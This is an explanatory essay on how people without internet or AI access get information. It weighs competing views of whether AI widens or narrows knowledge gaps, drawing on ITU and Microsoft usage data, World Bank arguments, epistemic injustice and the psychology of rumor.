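# How people without internet or AI access get information, and whether AI widens the gap

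## Who is cut off from the internet and from AI

About 2 billion people, roughly a quarter of humanity, do not use the internet. They learn about crop prices, illnesses, elections and border rules from the radio, officials, shopkeepers, neighbors and relatives on the phone. People online increasingly get the same kinds of facts from AI systems that answer questions, summarize several pages or rank what they see first. Such information is AI-mediated. Whether its spread leaves offline people worse informed is an open question. The long-standing knowledge gap hypothesis proposes that new information reaches better-off groups faster and so widens the differences in what people know. Testing it requires knowing who is offline, in what way, and who uses AI, and the counts of these groups are less precise than they appear.

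### Two billion people offline

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates internet use every year. In its edition of November 3, 2026, the ITU (2026) estimated that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, were online and 2 billion were offline, meaning they did not use the internet at all, for whatever reason. The number offline is falling slowly. The agency first published a figure of 2.2 billion for 2025 and later revised it to 2.1 billion, a change about as large as the decline from 2025 to 2026.

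The largest gap in the agency's headline figures is between high-income countries, where 93 percent of people use the internet, and low-income countries, where 32 percent do. The gap is smaller between urban areas (82 percent) and rural areas (63 percent), and smaller still between men (79 percent) and women (74 percent). Among people aged 15 to 24, 86 percent are online, compared with 74 percent of everyone else. These world averages each cover only one characteristic, so they don't show how many older rural women in low-income countries are online, though the share is presumably well below 32 percent.

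Phones have spread further than the internet. Worldwide, 84 percent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, and in low-income countries 57 percent do. Only 32 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, which suggests that about a quarter of the population there, perhaps more, own a phone but never go online. The comparison is loose because the phone figure leaves out young children. Calls and text messages can still reach people who have a phone but don't use the internet.

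Cost is part of the reason. In the least developed countries, a United Nations list of the poorest and most vulnerable economies, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1 percent of average income per head, according to the ITU. The world median is 1.2 percent, and the usual target for affordability is 2 percent. Someone there with half the average income would have to spend about 12 percent of it on the same plan. Mobile broadband subscribers in low-income countries also use less data, at 3.4 gigabytes a month per subscription, compared with 20 in high-income countries.

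### Living within reach of a signal

Most offline people could pick up a mobile signal where they live. Analysts therefore distinguish the coverage gap, which consists of people who live where there is no mobile internet signal, from the usage gap, which consists of people who live within reach of a signal but do not use mobile internet. The ITU estimates that 97 percent of the world's population has at least a 3G network, an older and slower standard, which leaves around 250 million people without one. They make up at most an eighth of the 2 billion people who are offline, and building more masts would not directly help the rest.

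The GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, reports a much larger number of people left out. Russo (2026), in *$3.5-trillion hides in digital divide*, summarized a September report by the association's research arm and the equipment maker Huawei. The report put mobile broadband coverage at almost 96 percent of the world's population and the usage gap at 3.1 billion people, or 38 percent. Russo's article describes these 3.1 billion people as offline, which conflicts with the figure of 2 billion people offline.

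The ITU counts anyone who uses the internet, over any connection and on anybody's device, while the GSMA counts only mobile internet use. A student who goes online only at a school computer is therefore an internet user for the ITU but part of the usage gap for the GSMA, as is a family with a fixed line and no mobile data. The two organizations probably also classify people who borrow a phone differently, since mobile operators can count subscribers more easily than borrowers.

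The 4 percent without coverage and the 38 percent in the usage gap add up to 42 percent of the world without mobile internet, while the ITU counts 24 percent as offline. The difference is 18 percent, or close to 1.5 billion people. Some of it probably comes from differences in data and dates. Much of the rest should be people who do go online, but on a device they don't carry with them, so they can look things up only some of the time and otherwise have to ask somebody.

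The GSMA report lists skills, confidence and trust among the barriers that keep people with mobile coverage offline. These barriers matter particularly for AI. The report notes that a voice assistant may spare a user from typing or reading, but the user still needs some way to recognize a fraud or a fabricated video.

### The forms of disconnection

The information people can get depends on how they are cut off. Someone with no phone relies on broadcasts, print and word of mouth. Someone with a basic phone, which handles calls and text messages but runs no apps, can also reach relatives in the city, call in to a radio station and use any service that works by recorded speech. When a smartphone owner cannot afford more data, the phone works much like a basic one, but it can still store and play files, so people can pass videos and documents from one phone to another without a network.

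The last case is one kind of intermittent connection, meaning internet use that is often interrupted by cost, weak signal, lack of power, a shared phone or a shutdown. The owner of a shared phone decides when others can use it and may see what they looked up, which is likely to discourage questions about contraception, debt or politics. People who borrow a phone in this way would count as online in a household survey that records only whether anyone has used the internet recently.

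A shutdown is a deliberate cut of internet or phone service by an authority. Unlike poverty or poor coverage, it disconnects everyone at once, including the neighbor an offline person would normally ask. If the authority cuts phone calls too, people also cannot call a relative in the city for information. Rules in a refugee camp or prison can bar a category of people from having phones, SIM cards or a connection, even if they have the money, skill and signal to get online. These people get information from staff, visitors, aid workers, other residents and whatever broadcasts the rules allow.

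Some people are online but still cannot use a given AI service. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) found that DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, was most popular where American services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited, with an estimated market share of 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 49 percent in Cuba. Language can also shut people out. Microsoft's analysts attribute part of South Korea's rise in AI use in late 2025, from 25.9 to 30.7 percent of working-age people, to models that had become much better at Korean. They expect use to rise in other languages as models improve at them, but many of those languages lack the large written record that models can learn from in Korean.

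### How Microsoft estimates who uses AI

Hardly anyone surveys AI use in poor countries. The figures that agencies and newspapers quote for the world as a whole often come from Microsoft, which infers them from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send back to the company. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the method. They define the AI user share as the proportion of people aged 15 to 64 who actively use AI tools, and estimate it for each country as a product:

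AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of population with a computer) × (mobile scaling factor)

For the first term, the researchers look for visits to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and fifteen other services among Windows users who have agreed to share data. They leave out people with under 90 minutes of use in a month. Where unusually few users share data, as in parts of Europe, they blend the country's figure with the world average.

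The second term corrects for the many people who have no computer. The team counts active Windows devices, scales the count up by Windows' share of the market and divides by the working-age population. It then rescales the results so that the country with the fewest computers per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The third term adds people who use AI on phones. It is based on each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic and assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers as web browsing does. Finally, the team subtracts an estimate of the number of people who use AI on both.

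This procedure is reasonable where computers are common, but where they are rare, each step depends on a guess. For example, if only 2 in 100 working-age people in the country with the fewest computers have one, and 30 percent of the Windows users there use AI, the true share of people who use AI on a computer is 0.6 percent. The floor of 0.1 raises the formula's result to 3 percent, five times too high, and the mobile factor then multiplies the error. Misra and colleagues added the floor because without it such countries "could yield unrealistically low AI usage estimates". That may be so, but a constant the researchers chose then largely determines the estimates for the poorest places.

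Many of those places have no estimate of their own. Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda all receive the same East African average, 6.37 percent. When Misra and colleagues divide AI users by internet users, Burundi comes out at 55 percent, above France at 45. That ranking is hard to believe, and it arises because the regional average was applied to a country where only about one person in nine is online.

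The measure can also undercount AI use. A person who uses an AI assistant inside a messaging app and never uses a Windows computer doesn't appear in the data. The paper acknowledges that the measure is "inherently biased toward desktop platforms" and that its assumptions about phones are difficult to validate. The estimated level of AI use in a low-income country is therefore a rough guess that could be too high or too low. Estimates of change over time are somewhat more reliable, provided that the biases stay about the same from one edition to the next.

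Misra and colleagues found that, among economies with their own estimates, 23 percent of connected people used AI in the 15 with the lowest internet use, compared with 20 percent in the others. They conclude that the main obstacle is access and that demand already exists. They may be right, but the floor raises estimates in exactly this kind of economy, and where few people are online, those few tend to be richer and better educated than the people who would come online next. Misra and colleagues also expect that newly connected users may take up AI more slowly.

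### Measuring the gap between North and South

Microsoft also groups countries into a Global North of wealthy industrial economies, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand, and a Global South that includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the figures for three periods. The last row comes from a Thai summary by the news agency InfoQuest (2026) of Microsoft's second-quarter edition, which was released on September 21, 2026. The ratios are calculated from the shares.

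| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South has grown in percentage points with every edition, but the ratio has hardly changed. A working-age person in the North was 1.75 times as likely to use AI as one in the South at the start of the series and 1.78 times as likely at the end. Microsoft wrote in January 2026 that adoption had grown nearly twice as fast in the North, comparing a rise of 1.8 points there with 1.0 in the South. Relative to their starting levels, the North had grown by 7.9 percent and the South by 7.6 percent. In the second quarter of 2026,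 relative growth was slightly faster in the South, at 5.2 percent against 4.7 percent in the North.

Both calculations are correct, but they suit different questions. The gap in percentage points measures how many more people in every hundred have the tool in one place than in the other, which matters most if AI users gain something that non-users lack. The ratio better shows whether the South is following the same path from a lower base. If two groups grow at the same percentage rate, the gap in points must widen until the leading group starts to run out of non-users. So although the gap has widened since early 2025, this is weak evidence that the South is departing from that path, and four readings over about a year would give little support to any trend.

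Internet access partly explains the gap in AI use between North and South. In the first-quarter edition, Microsoft lists 90.1 percent of people in the North as internet users and 65.7 percent in the South. Dividing AI use by internet use gives about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South, a ratio of 1.3, down from 1.79. The calculation is rough because the bases do not match exactly, but it suggests that getting everyone online would close perhaps half of the gap, with the rest due to skills, language, price and interest. The difference is smaller for electricity, at 98.1 percent against 88.9, but still large for basic digital skills, at 70.1 against 48.2. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) puts the number of people who lack the basics for taking part in the AI economy at nearly four billion, about twice the number offline.

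Even in the North, most people do not use AI by this measure. Worldwide, 18.8 percent of working-age people, or about a billion, used it in the second quarter of 2026. Many of the others are online and still get information through AI, such as summaries above search results or feeds in which AI selects what they see. National averages also don't show who within a country uses AI, and a village in a country with 15 percent adoption may well have no users.

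### How a fact reaches an offline household

People in such a village can still learn things that others found online. Suppose a clinic moves its vaccination day from Thursday to Tuesday and posts the change in a messaging group. A shopkeeper with a smartphone reads the post and tells a customer who has no connection. The customer then tells a neighbor, who has no phone and is looking after two infants. The shopkeeper is an intermediary, meaning a person or station that has access and passes information on to people who don't. A radio presenter who reads the notice on air would be one too.

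The woman cannot see the post, and the clinic is a long walk away, so all she has is a rumor. Researchers use that word for any unverified claim in circulation, which may turn out to be true or false. This one is true, but it may have lost a detail as it spread, such as that the new day applies only to children under one. If the shopkeeper had asked a chatbot for the date instead of reading the post, the woman would be acting on information from AI without having used a device herself, and the date would be wrong if the chatbot's information was out of date.

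She can usually find out the day of the session by asking a nurse. This is harder if measles is spreading, the clinic's poster still lists Thursday, the radio has announced Tuesday, and a health worker has told someone that the session is cancelled. Researchers use the term "information vacuum" for situations in which people urgently need facts that official sources do not supply, or supply inconsistently. She then has to choose between the claims based on little more than what she thinks of the people who passed them on.

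## Four views of what AI does to people outside it

The woman with two infants and several conflicting dates for a vaccination session doesn't use AI, but the shopkeeper, the nurse and the radio presenter may. Scholars and institutions disagree about how that will affect her. Some expect her to fall further behind people who are online, while others expect expert advice to reach her for the first time. Others argue that technology matters less than whether the clinic tells people its plans and whether people believe the clinic. A fourth view, which nobody has argued in full, is that people outside a shared system avoid some of its errors.

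### AI widens the gap

In 1970 Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien of the University of Minnesota proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*. They argued that when the mass media bring more information into a society, people of higher socioeconomic status, which they measured by education, learn it faster than people of lower status, so the gap in knowledge between the groups tends to grow. Because the hypothesis is about rates of learning, the gap can grow even if everyone learns something.

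They gave five reasons for the gap. Educated people read and understand more easily, start with more background knowledge, and have more acquaintances who discuss public affairs. They are also more likely to seek out public affairs news, accept it and remember it. Finally, newspapers and magazines, which carried most of this news, catered to them. Only the last reason concerns the medium, so giving everyone the same newspaper would not have closed the gap.

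People who argue that AI widens the gap apply this reasoning to a new medium. They say AI tools reach richer, better educated and connected people first, while people who are offline can't use them at all. Early users also get more out of the tools because they know what to ask and can often tell when an answer is wrong. And because the tools keep improving, early users have moved on to better ones by the time the next group arrives.

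The Minnesota team meant the hypothesis for information of general public interest and thought it applied less to "audience-specific topics" such as stock prices, sports and lawn care, according to the encyclopedia article *Knowledge gap hypothesis*. People presumably learn about such topics when they have a reason to, whatever their schooling. Kwak's *Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis* (1999) found something similar within politics. The difference in knowledge between education groups was significantly smaller among people who took an active part in the 1992 American presidential campaign. Offline people have strong reasons to seek much of the information they need, such as maize prices or the date of a vaccination session. The original hypothesis therefore gives less reason to expect a widening gap in that kind of information than in, say, knowledge of foreign policy.

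Decades of tests support part of the hypothesis. *What we do and don’t know* (Lind and Boomgaarden, 2019) pooled studies published between 1966 and 2018 and confirmed that more educated people know more. This held regardless of where researchers collected the data, but only for topics that were not politically contested. The analysis also found support for the central claim that more media information widens the difference. Television kept gaps roughly as they were, while print and especially online media appeared to widen them. According to *Knowledge gap hypothesis*, an earlier meta-analysis of 46 studies (Hwang and Jeong, 2009) found that gaps stayed constant over time. It is therefore well established that a gap exists, but less certain that it grows. This research also compares people by education rather than by access, so it offers only indirect evidence about people who cannot use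 a medium at all.

Two papers from 2026 extend the argument to AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, Morisco (2026) argues that access is losing importance because many AI tools require no special skills, and that the gap now depends on how well people judge the output. A search engine lets users choose among sources, whereas a chatbot gives an answer that may have no identifiable source. Morisco assumes that educated users will more often question the answer and check it against other sources, while less educated users will rely on it directly. The paper is conceptual and contains no data.

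Morisco's starting point is wrong for the 2 billion people who are offline, because access still determines whether they can use the tools. But the idea may apply to them indirectly. When the shopkeeper passes on a chatbot's answer, the customer cannot ask a follow-up question, open a link or even tell that the answer came from a machine. The customer depends on the shopkeeper's skill in judging AI output as well as on the shopkeeper's honesty.

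Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, give access more weight. They describe inequalities of money, education and geography. The most capable models require a subscription. Schooling helps people write good prompts and notice a model's limits. Rich countries and cities have most of the fast connections, and the dominant models were trained mainly on English-language and Western text. Lund and Teel call AI a multiplier of existing capabilities. A researcher uses it to speed up already sophisticated work, while a person with little schooling uses it to get answers to questions, a real but smaller gain. If they are right, AI can help both people and still widen the gap between them. Lund and Teel offer no measurements either.

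The measurements track how much people use AI rather than what they know, and they give this view mixed support. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used browsing data from the firm Comscore and found that the gap in AI adoption between high- and low-income households was, if anything, growing. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) cites Microsoft as reporting a widening gap in AI use between the Global North and South, but the widening is clear only when the gap is measured in percentage points.

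Other evidence suggests that AI divides people by education less than the internet once did. For each of 16 European countries, Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, compared recent use of generative AI in 2025 with internet use in the year between 2003 and 2010 when about the same share of people had used the internet. The median gap in use between people with high and low education was 28.6 percentage points for AI and 56.4 for the internet, and the gap was smaller for AI in 15 of the 16 countries. Europeans have become better educated since then, which may explain part of the difference. When Watanabe matched the years in ways that took education into account, which was possible in only seven or eight countries, the AI gap was smaller by 10 or 11 points instead of about 28. The sample also leaves out most of the countries where the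 internet spread early. The result is still evidence against assuming that each new technology divides people more than the last, but these figures don't measure how well people use AI or what they learn from it.

### AI narrows the gap

The fullest case for the opposite view is the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that year's edition of its World Development Report. The Bank argues that poorer countries have too few doctors, agronomists, teachers and skilled officials, and that training more can take generations. AI can now do part of these experts' work. It can help people with less training enter skilled occupations, let more available workers take on tasks from scarce specialists, and make existing workers more productive. Since using AI costs far less than building it, expert knowledge could reach people who have never had it. When it launched the report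 in August, the World Bank (2026) predicted that developing countries could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

People who are offline can often benefit from AI without using it themselves. In Bangladesh, the World Bank reports, AI-generated medical imaging raised the number of patients screened each day for a diabetic eye complication by nearly 40 percent. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms and saved others as much as $560. Teachers in Sierra Leone have used an AI assistant to plan lessons, so their pupils may benefit. In each case, only an intermediary, such as a nurse or teacher, needs power, a device and a connection.

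The Bank advises governments to adopt, adapt and then advance AI. Adopting means using existing tools as they are. Adapting means fitting existing models to local languages, laws, diseases and crops. Advancing means building frontier models, the most capable of their time, and the data centers that run them. The Bank thinks every country needs to adopt and adapt AI, only a few can afford to advance it, and adapting will bring developing countries the largest benefits. Adapting includes what the Bank calls small AI, meaning cheap, narrow tools that run on ordinary devices with little or no connection.

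On this account, poor countries don't need to build large models because others have already paid for them. The Bank expects five American companies to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than the annual output of many countries. Serving another user with an existing model costs very little. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. For a model about as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT, the price of a million tokens fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. Developers can also download and modify open models, or connect a model to a database of local documents. The city government of Buenos Aires used such a database to improve its WhatsApp chatbot, which guides residents through more than 1,300 official procedures. The Bank cautions that the opportunity may not last, since the share of open models among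 notable new releases fell from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025.

The argument depends on people being able to adopt AI, which takes reliable electricity, internet access and basic education. Adapting it also takes computing power, local data and technical skills. Many of the places where offline people live lack these things. The World Bank reports that in sub-Saharan Africa, 32 percent of rural schools have no regular electricity, 68 percent have no consistent internet access, and 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. The Bank warns that without deliberate action, AI could widen gaps between countries and increase inequality within them. Despite its optimism, then, the argument leads to the same forecast as the knowledge gap argument if governments do nothing.

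Some of the Bank's own evidence shows that the conditions are far from being met. By April 2025, nearly a quarter of internet users in rich countries had taken up ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries and only 0.7 percent in low-income ones. Since most people in low-income countries are offline, that is roughly two in every thousand inhabitants. Misra and colleagues estimated far higher AI use among connected people in the least connected economies, at 23 percent. The 0.7 and 23 percent figures cover different tools, dates and countries, but they are too far apart for both to be a good guide to the number of potential intermediaries.

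Access alone may not be enough either. In Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small business owners on stock, customers and marketing. The World Bank reports that it helped only businesses that were already doing well, whose owners were better at choosing and applying the advice. This is the multiplier that Lund and Teel describe, and it appeared among people who all had the tool. Evidence from health care is thin. Of 9,762 studies of AI in digital health, 57 tested tools for frontline care with real patients and staff in low-resource settings, and 17 provided causal evidence of an effect on health, quality of care or efficiency.

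### Disclosure and trust matter more than connection

Writers who consider connection secondary start from facts that an institution decides, such as when a clinic session takes place, who qualifies for aid, or whether a border will open. If the institution withholds the answer or gives several, no device can supply it. Even if everyone in the woman's village had a smartphone and a free chatbot, the clinic's poster would still list Thursday, the radio would still have announced Tuesday, and the chatbot would have no better source. People who cannot check a claim have to judge whoever makes it, so a true announcement from a distrusted office may persuade fewer people than a neighbor's guess. On this view, what people believe about such matters depends mainly on disclosure and trust, and a better connection mostly spreads existing claims faster.

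Research on information vacuums supports the part about disclosure. Scholars who studied refugees in Greece, many of whom had smartphones, traced rumors there largely to how authorities handled information. The part about trust draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, whose *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Fricker illustrates it with Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury refuses to believe a Black defendant. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts for an experience because the people who have that experience play little part in shaping shared ideas. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it struggled to explain, even to themselves, what was wrong.

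Testimonial injustice can help create an information vacuum. If a ministry dismisses villagers' reports of a fever because the villagers are poor or unschooled, its announcements about the fever will be wrong, and the villagers will have reason to ignore the next one. *Equity Bias* (2026) makes the related argument that communities without technical infrastructure, schooling or institutional access have no part in shaping AI systems that determine what knowledge counts. Lund and Teel connect AI with hermeneutical injustice. They note that formally published text dominates the training data, while oral traditions are marginal. A chatbot might therefore have no concept for an illness that a community knows well, and a user from elsewhere would not notice the omission.

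*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) proposes quantifying such problems by applying inequality indices, like those economists use for income, to goods such as credibility and authority. It distinguishes inequality in who holds these goods from inequality in the opportunities that a system's decisions give people. For example, people in a village could have the same access to a chatbot as people in a city but far less standing to correct it.

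Fricker's theory covers only part of the argument. Testimonial injustice is a wrong to speakers, and Fricker set aside the unfair distribution of information and education as a different kind of problem. The woman waiting for a date is a hearer, and she may have good reason to distrust officials if they have misled her before. The philosopher Heidi Grasswick has argued that institutions can also wrong people by giving them good reason for distrust, because those people then can't benefit from what the institutions know.

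The claim that connection is secondary is convincing for facts that an institution controls, but much less so for general knowledge. People don't need an official announcement to learn how to mix a rehydration drink for a sick child or recognize a diseased cassava leaf. Someone with a connection can look this up and compare several answers. A connection also makes it easier to compare what different officials say, and cheaper for willing officials to share information.

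### Distance from shared systems can protect

Offline people also have knowledge of their own, and some writers on local knowledge give reasons to think they could be worse off if they replaced it. The best known is the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* (1998) examines ambitious plans that failed, from scientific forestry in Germany to forced resettlement in Tanzania. Scott argued that planners simplify a place to manage it, and in doing so discard the practical knowledge that made it work. He called this knowledge *mētis*, a Greek word for practical skill and cunning.

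One of Scott's examples is the advice Native Americans gave European settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. A fixed calendar date would be wrong in some years and places. Oak leaves grow in response to the warmth of that particular spring, so the planting time under this rule varies with the valley and the year.

An AI system trained on data from one place can work poorly in another. The World Bank describes a model that researchers trained on British hospital records to sort suspected COVID-19 patients. It performed much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. In Thailand, an eye-screening tool rejected more than 20 percent of the images nurses took because the lighting in the clinics did not match its training conditions, and the nurses went back to reading patients' written histories. In Nigeria, an AI tool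 recommended too many laboratory tests because it had learned the medical practices of rich countries. These tools predate today's models, which may well make fewer such mistakes. The Bank recommends adapting tools to each place, but an experienced nurse may be better off without a tool that nobody has adapted.

Separate sources also make separate mistakes. Imagine five villages that each test whether a new seed suits their district. Each village judges correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. If they compare results and follow the majority, the probability that they are right is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five villages are right:

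10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If all five instead ask the same AI system, and it is right 80 percent of the time, each village is more likely to be right than it was on its own, but the majority is right only 80 percent of the time instead of 84. The probability that all five are wrong rises from about 1 in 400 (0.3⁵) to 1 in 5. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved that a majority of independent judges, each more often right than wrong, is more likely to be right than any one of them. A related idea underlies network models of belief in which fewer links sometimes help a group find the truth.

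However, the villages benefit from their independence only if they eventually compare results, and a village that never did would be better off with the AI system. Complete isolation would also let local errors persist, such as a belief that a certain herb cures measles, because nobody would bring contrary evidence.

The argument for distance is a reconstruction from several sources, and no single author defends all of it. Scott was writing about state planning rather than AI or isolation, and denied making a blanket case against planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek emphasized in 1945 the value of knowing "the particular circumstances of time and place", but concluded that prices should connect the people who have such knowledge. Condorcet's theorem is about voting. The claim that offline people are safer from error also assumes that AI's mistakes don't reach them through other people.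 A village without a signal is less protected if its shopkeeper passes on a chatbot's answers.

### Relative gap and absolute loss

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A relative gap widens when offline people fall further behind others, which can happen even if they know more than before. An absolute loss means they know less than before. Suppose 100 facts would be useful in a farming season, and an online household knows 50 of them and an offline household 30. The table shows what could happen after AI arrives.

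| Situation | Online household | Offline household | Difference | Online divided by offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.67 |
| Both learn, the online household much more | 80 | 40 | 40 | 2.00 |
| Both learn, the offline household more in proportion | 80 | 50 | 30 | 1.60 |
| The offline household partly catches up | 80 | 65 | 15 | 1.23 |
| The offline household loses a source | 80 | 25 | 55 | 3.20 |

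If the offline household learns ten facts from neighbors who use AI, it knows a third more than before, but the difference between the households doubles. If it learns twenty, the difference grows from 20 to 30 but the ratio falls, so it is accurate to say either that the gap widened or that it narrowed. The offline household knows less than before only in the bottom row, where the local radio station might have dropped its farming program because most of its listeners had turned to chatbots.

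The two measures also give conflicting results in real data. In Portugal, 63.4 percent of highly educated people and 14.6 percent of people with low education used generative AI in 2025, according to Watanabe. In 2007, when a similar share of the whole population used the internet, the figures for internet use were 89.5 and 23.9 percent. The difference between the groups is smaller for AI (49 percentage points, compared with 66 for the internet), but the ratio is larger (4.3, compared with 3.7).

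In the World Bank's most optimistic growth scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year in developing countries and from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced economies. Developing countries would grow faster than without AI, but they would catch up with advanced economies more slowly because their lead in growth would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3.

Whether a relative gap does harm depends on the kind of information. Someone who learns a vaccination date after a neighbor does loses nothing as long as the clinic has enough doses. In bargaining, however, a relative gap can do harm. A farmer who knows last week's maize price is better informed than one who knows no price, but a trader with today's price and a forecast can still buy the crop cheaply. If AI improves the trader's information more than the farmer's, the farmer may earn less despite being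 better informed than before.

Counting known facts also ignores false beliefs. A household that learns thirty true things and five false ones from a chatbot may make worse decisions than before if one of the false ones is a pesticide dose. The argument for distance depends on this possibility, so a survey that counted only known facts could not test it.

### Where the views disagree about facts

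Researchers can investigate much of this dispute. The World Bank's case holds only if AI-mediated information reaches people who don't use AI and is still accurate when it does. If nurses, teachers and shopkeepers rarely use the tools, or garble what they pass on, the knowledge gap argument's forecast is more likely to be right.

Whether AI widens the gap also depends on who gains most from the same tool. The Kenyan businesses suggest that already capable people gain most, but the World Bank also cites evidence that AI helps less experienced workers in customer support, professional writing and software development perform more advanced tasks. Those workers had jobs, literacy and an internet connection, so it is unclear which result would hold for a farmer using a voice line (a phone number that plays or records spoken messages).

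Radio stations, agricultural advisers and local newspapers could lose audiences, money or staff as people online turn to AI. Everyone who still relies on them would then probably be worse off in absolute terms. But if these sources use AI to produce better programs and advice at lower cost, offline people would gain.

Researchers can test how much connection itself matters when a network goes down or arrives while officials behave as before. Those who put disclosure and trust first would expect the accuracy of people's beliefs to change little. They would expect a greater improvement when an official starts to give clear and consistent answers, even on paper. If the knowledge gap argument is right, people who lose the network should become less well informed. If the argument for distance is right, they could become better informed on some topics, provided that they had relied on the network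 for false claims and have a better source to fall back on.

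## How people judge unverified claims when reliable news is scarce

All of these predictions depend on how people decide what to believe when they cannot look it up. Psychologists and sociologists studied this long before the internet, mostly by collecting rumors in wartime and after disasters. Later evidence has cast doubt on two assumptions many of them made, that rumors are usually false and that the people who repeat them are gullible.

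### Rumors after the 1934 Bihar earthquake

On January 15, 1934, an earthquake of magnitude 8.1 or more struck northern India and Nepal. It killed about 8,500 people in Nepal and between 7,000 and 20,000 in India, where the region of Bihar suffered most. Jamuna Prasad, a social psychologist, began collecting rumors in the city of Patna. He interviewed people and listed newspaper accounts to find out why the rumors spread, according to Marcussen in *Experiencing the Extraordinary and the Ordinary*, the opening chapter of a history of the disaster.

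Prasad argued that an unexplained change leaves people with a distracting sense of incompleteness, which they try to remove by filling in what is missing. Few people in Bihar could have done so from experience, since the last major earthquake there had struck in 1833, with no reported deaths in India. Prasad also thought that a group develops its rumors together, so a psychologist could not explain them by studying each person alone.

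The psychologist Leon Festinger later made the study famous as an example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. He argued that the rumors spread among people who had felt the shock but suffered no damage. In his view, they were frightened without an obvious reason, and rumors of further disasters gave them one. Marcussen disputes this reading. Patna suffered less than the worst-hit areas, but officials recorded almost 150 deaths in the district, and many houses in the city lay in ruins. People there had good reason to be afraid, and they lacked reliable information about what would happen next.

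A list of rumors does not show how many people believed each one, and people's actions are not reliable evidence of what they believed. DiFonzo reports in the encyclopedia entry *Rumors* that people acted on the earthquake rumors without believing them.

### Importance times ambiguity

In 1947 the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman published *The Psychology of Rumor*, which proposed what they called the basic law of rumor:

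R ~ i × a

The amount of rumor in circulation (R) varies with how important the subject is to the people concerned (i) and how ambiguous the evidence about it is (a).

Because Allport and Postman's formula multiplies importance by ambiguity, there is no rumor if either is zero. Suppose a vaccination date has an importance of 8 out of 10 to a mother and the evidence about it has an ambiguity of 5, for a product of 40. If the clinic then confirms the date beyond doubt, ambiguity falls to zero and so does the rumor, however much she cares. If Allport and Postman had added the two factors, her concern alone would keep the rumor going at a strength of 8. Each factor also matters more when the other is high. Removing one point of ambiguity lowers the product by 8 for this mother, but by only 2 for a neighbor who gives the date an importance of 2. Clear information should therefore reduce rumor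 most on the subjects people care about most.

These numbers are only an illustration. Allport and Postman adapted the formula from earlier work on how people make predictions and did not derive it from data about rumors. In the encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani wrote that the formula identified the important variables but that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship between them. Testing whether the variables multiply would require scales with a true zero and equal steps, and researchers have struggled to measure importance at all.

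The evidence for each factor separately is better. In the 1940s Festinger and colleagues studied a rumor in a housing project. The rumor was that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Among residents with children aged one to five, 62 percent had heard it, compared with 28 percent of other residents. These parents had more at stake, though they may also have talked to each other more.

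In 1955, Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick tested how ambiguity affects the spread of rumors at a girls' school. They planted a rumor by hinting to several students that someone had stolen examination papers. Then, in some classes, the principal interrupted the lesson and took a girl away without explanation. Students who saw this passed on the rumor at nearly twice the rate of those who did not. Because the researchers staged the event, this result is more convincing than a correlation.

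### Anxiety and belief

The formula leaves out emotion. The psychologist Ralph Rosnow reviewed the research in 1991 and concluded that people spread rumors to cope with anxiety as well as uncertainty. He also added credulity, meaning how much people believe a claim, because they tend to pass on what they find credible. When people are very anxious, however, they pay less attention to whether a story makes sense.

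In *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, Walker and Beckerle (1987) tested how anxiety affects the spread of rumors among 24 college students who were waiting to retake an examination orally. Half watched a classmate fail, while the rest reviewed easy sample questions. The students who had seen the failure repeated a rumor more eagerly. With only 12 students in each group, the experiment gives little information about the size of the effect.

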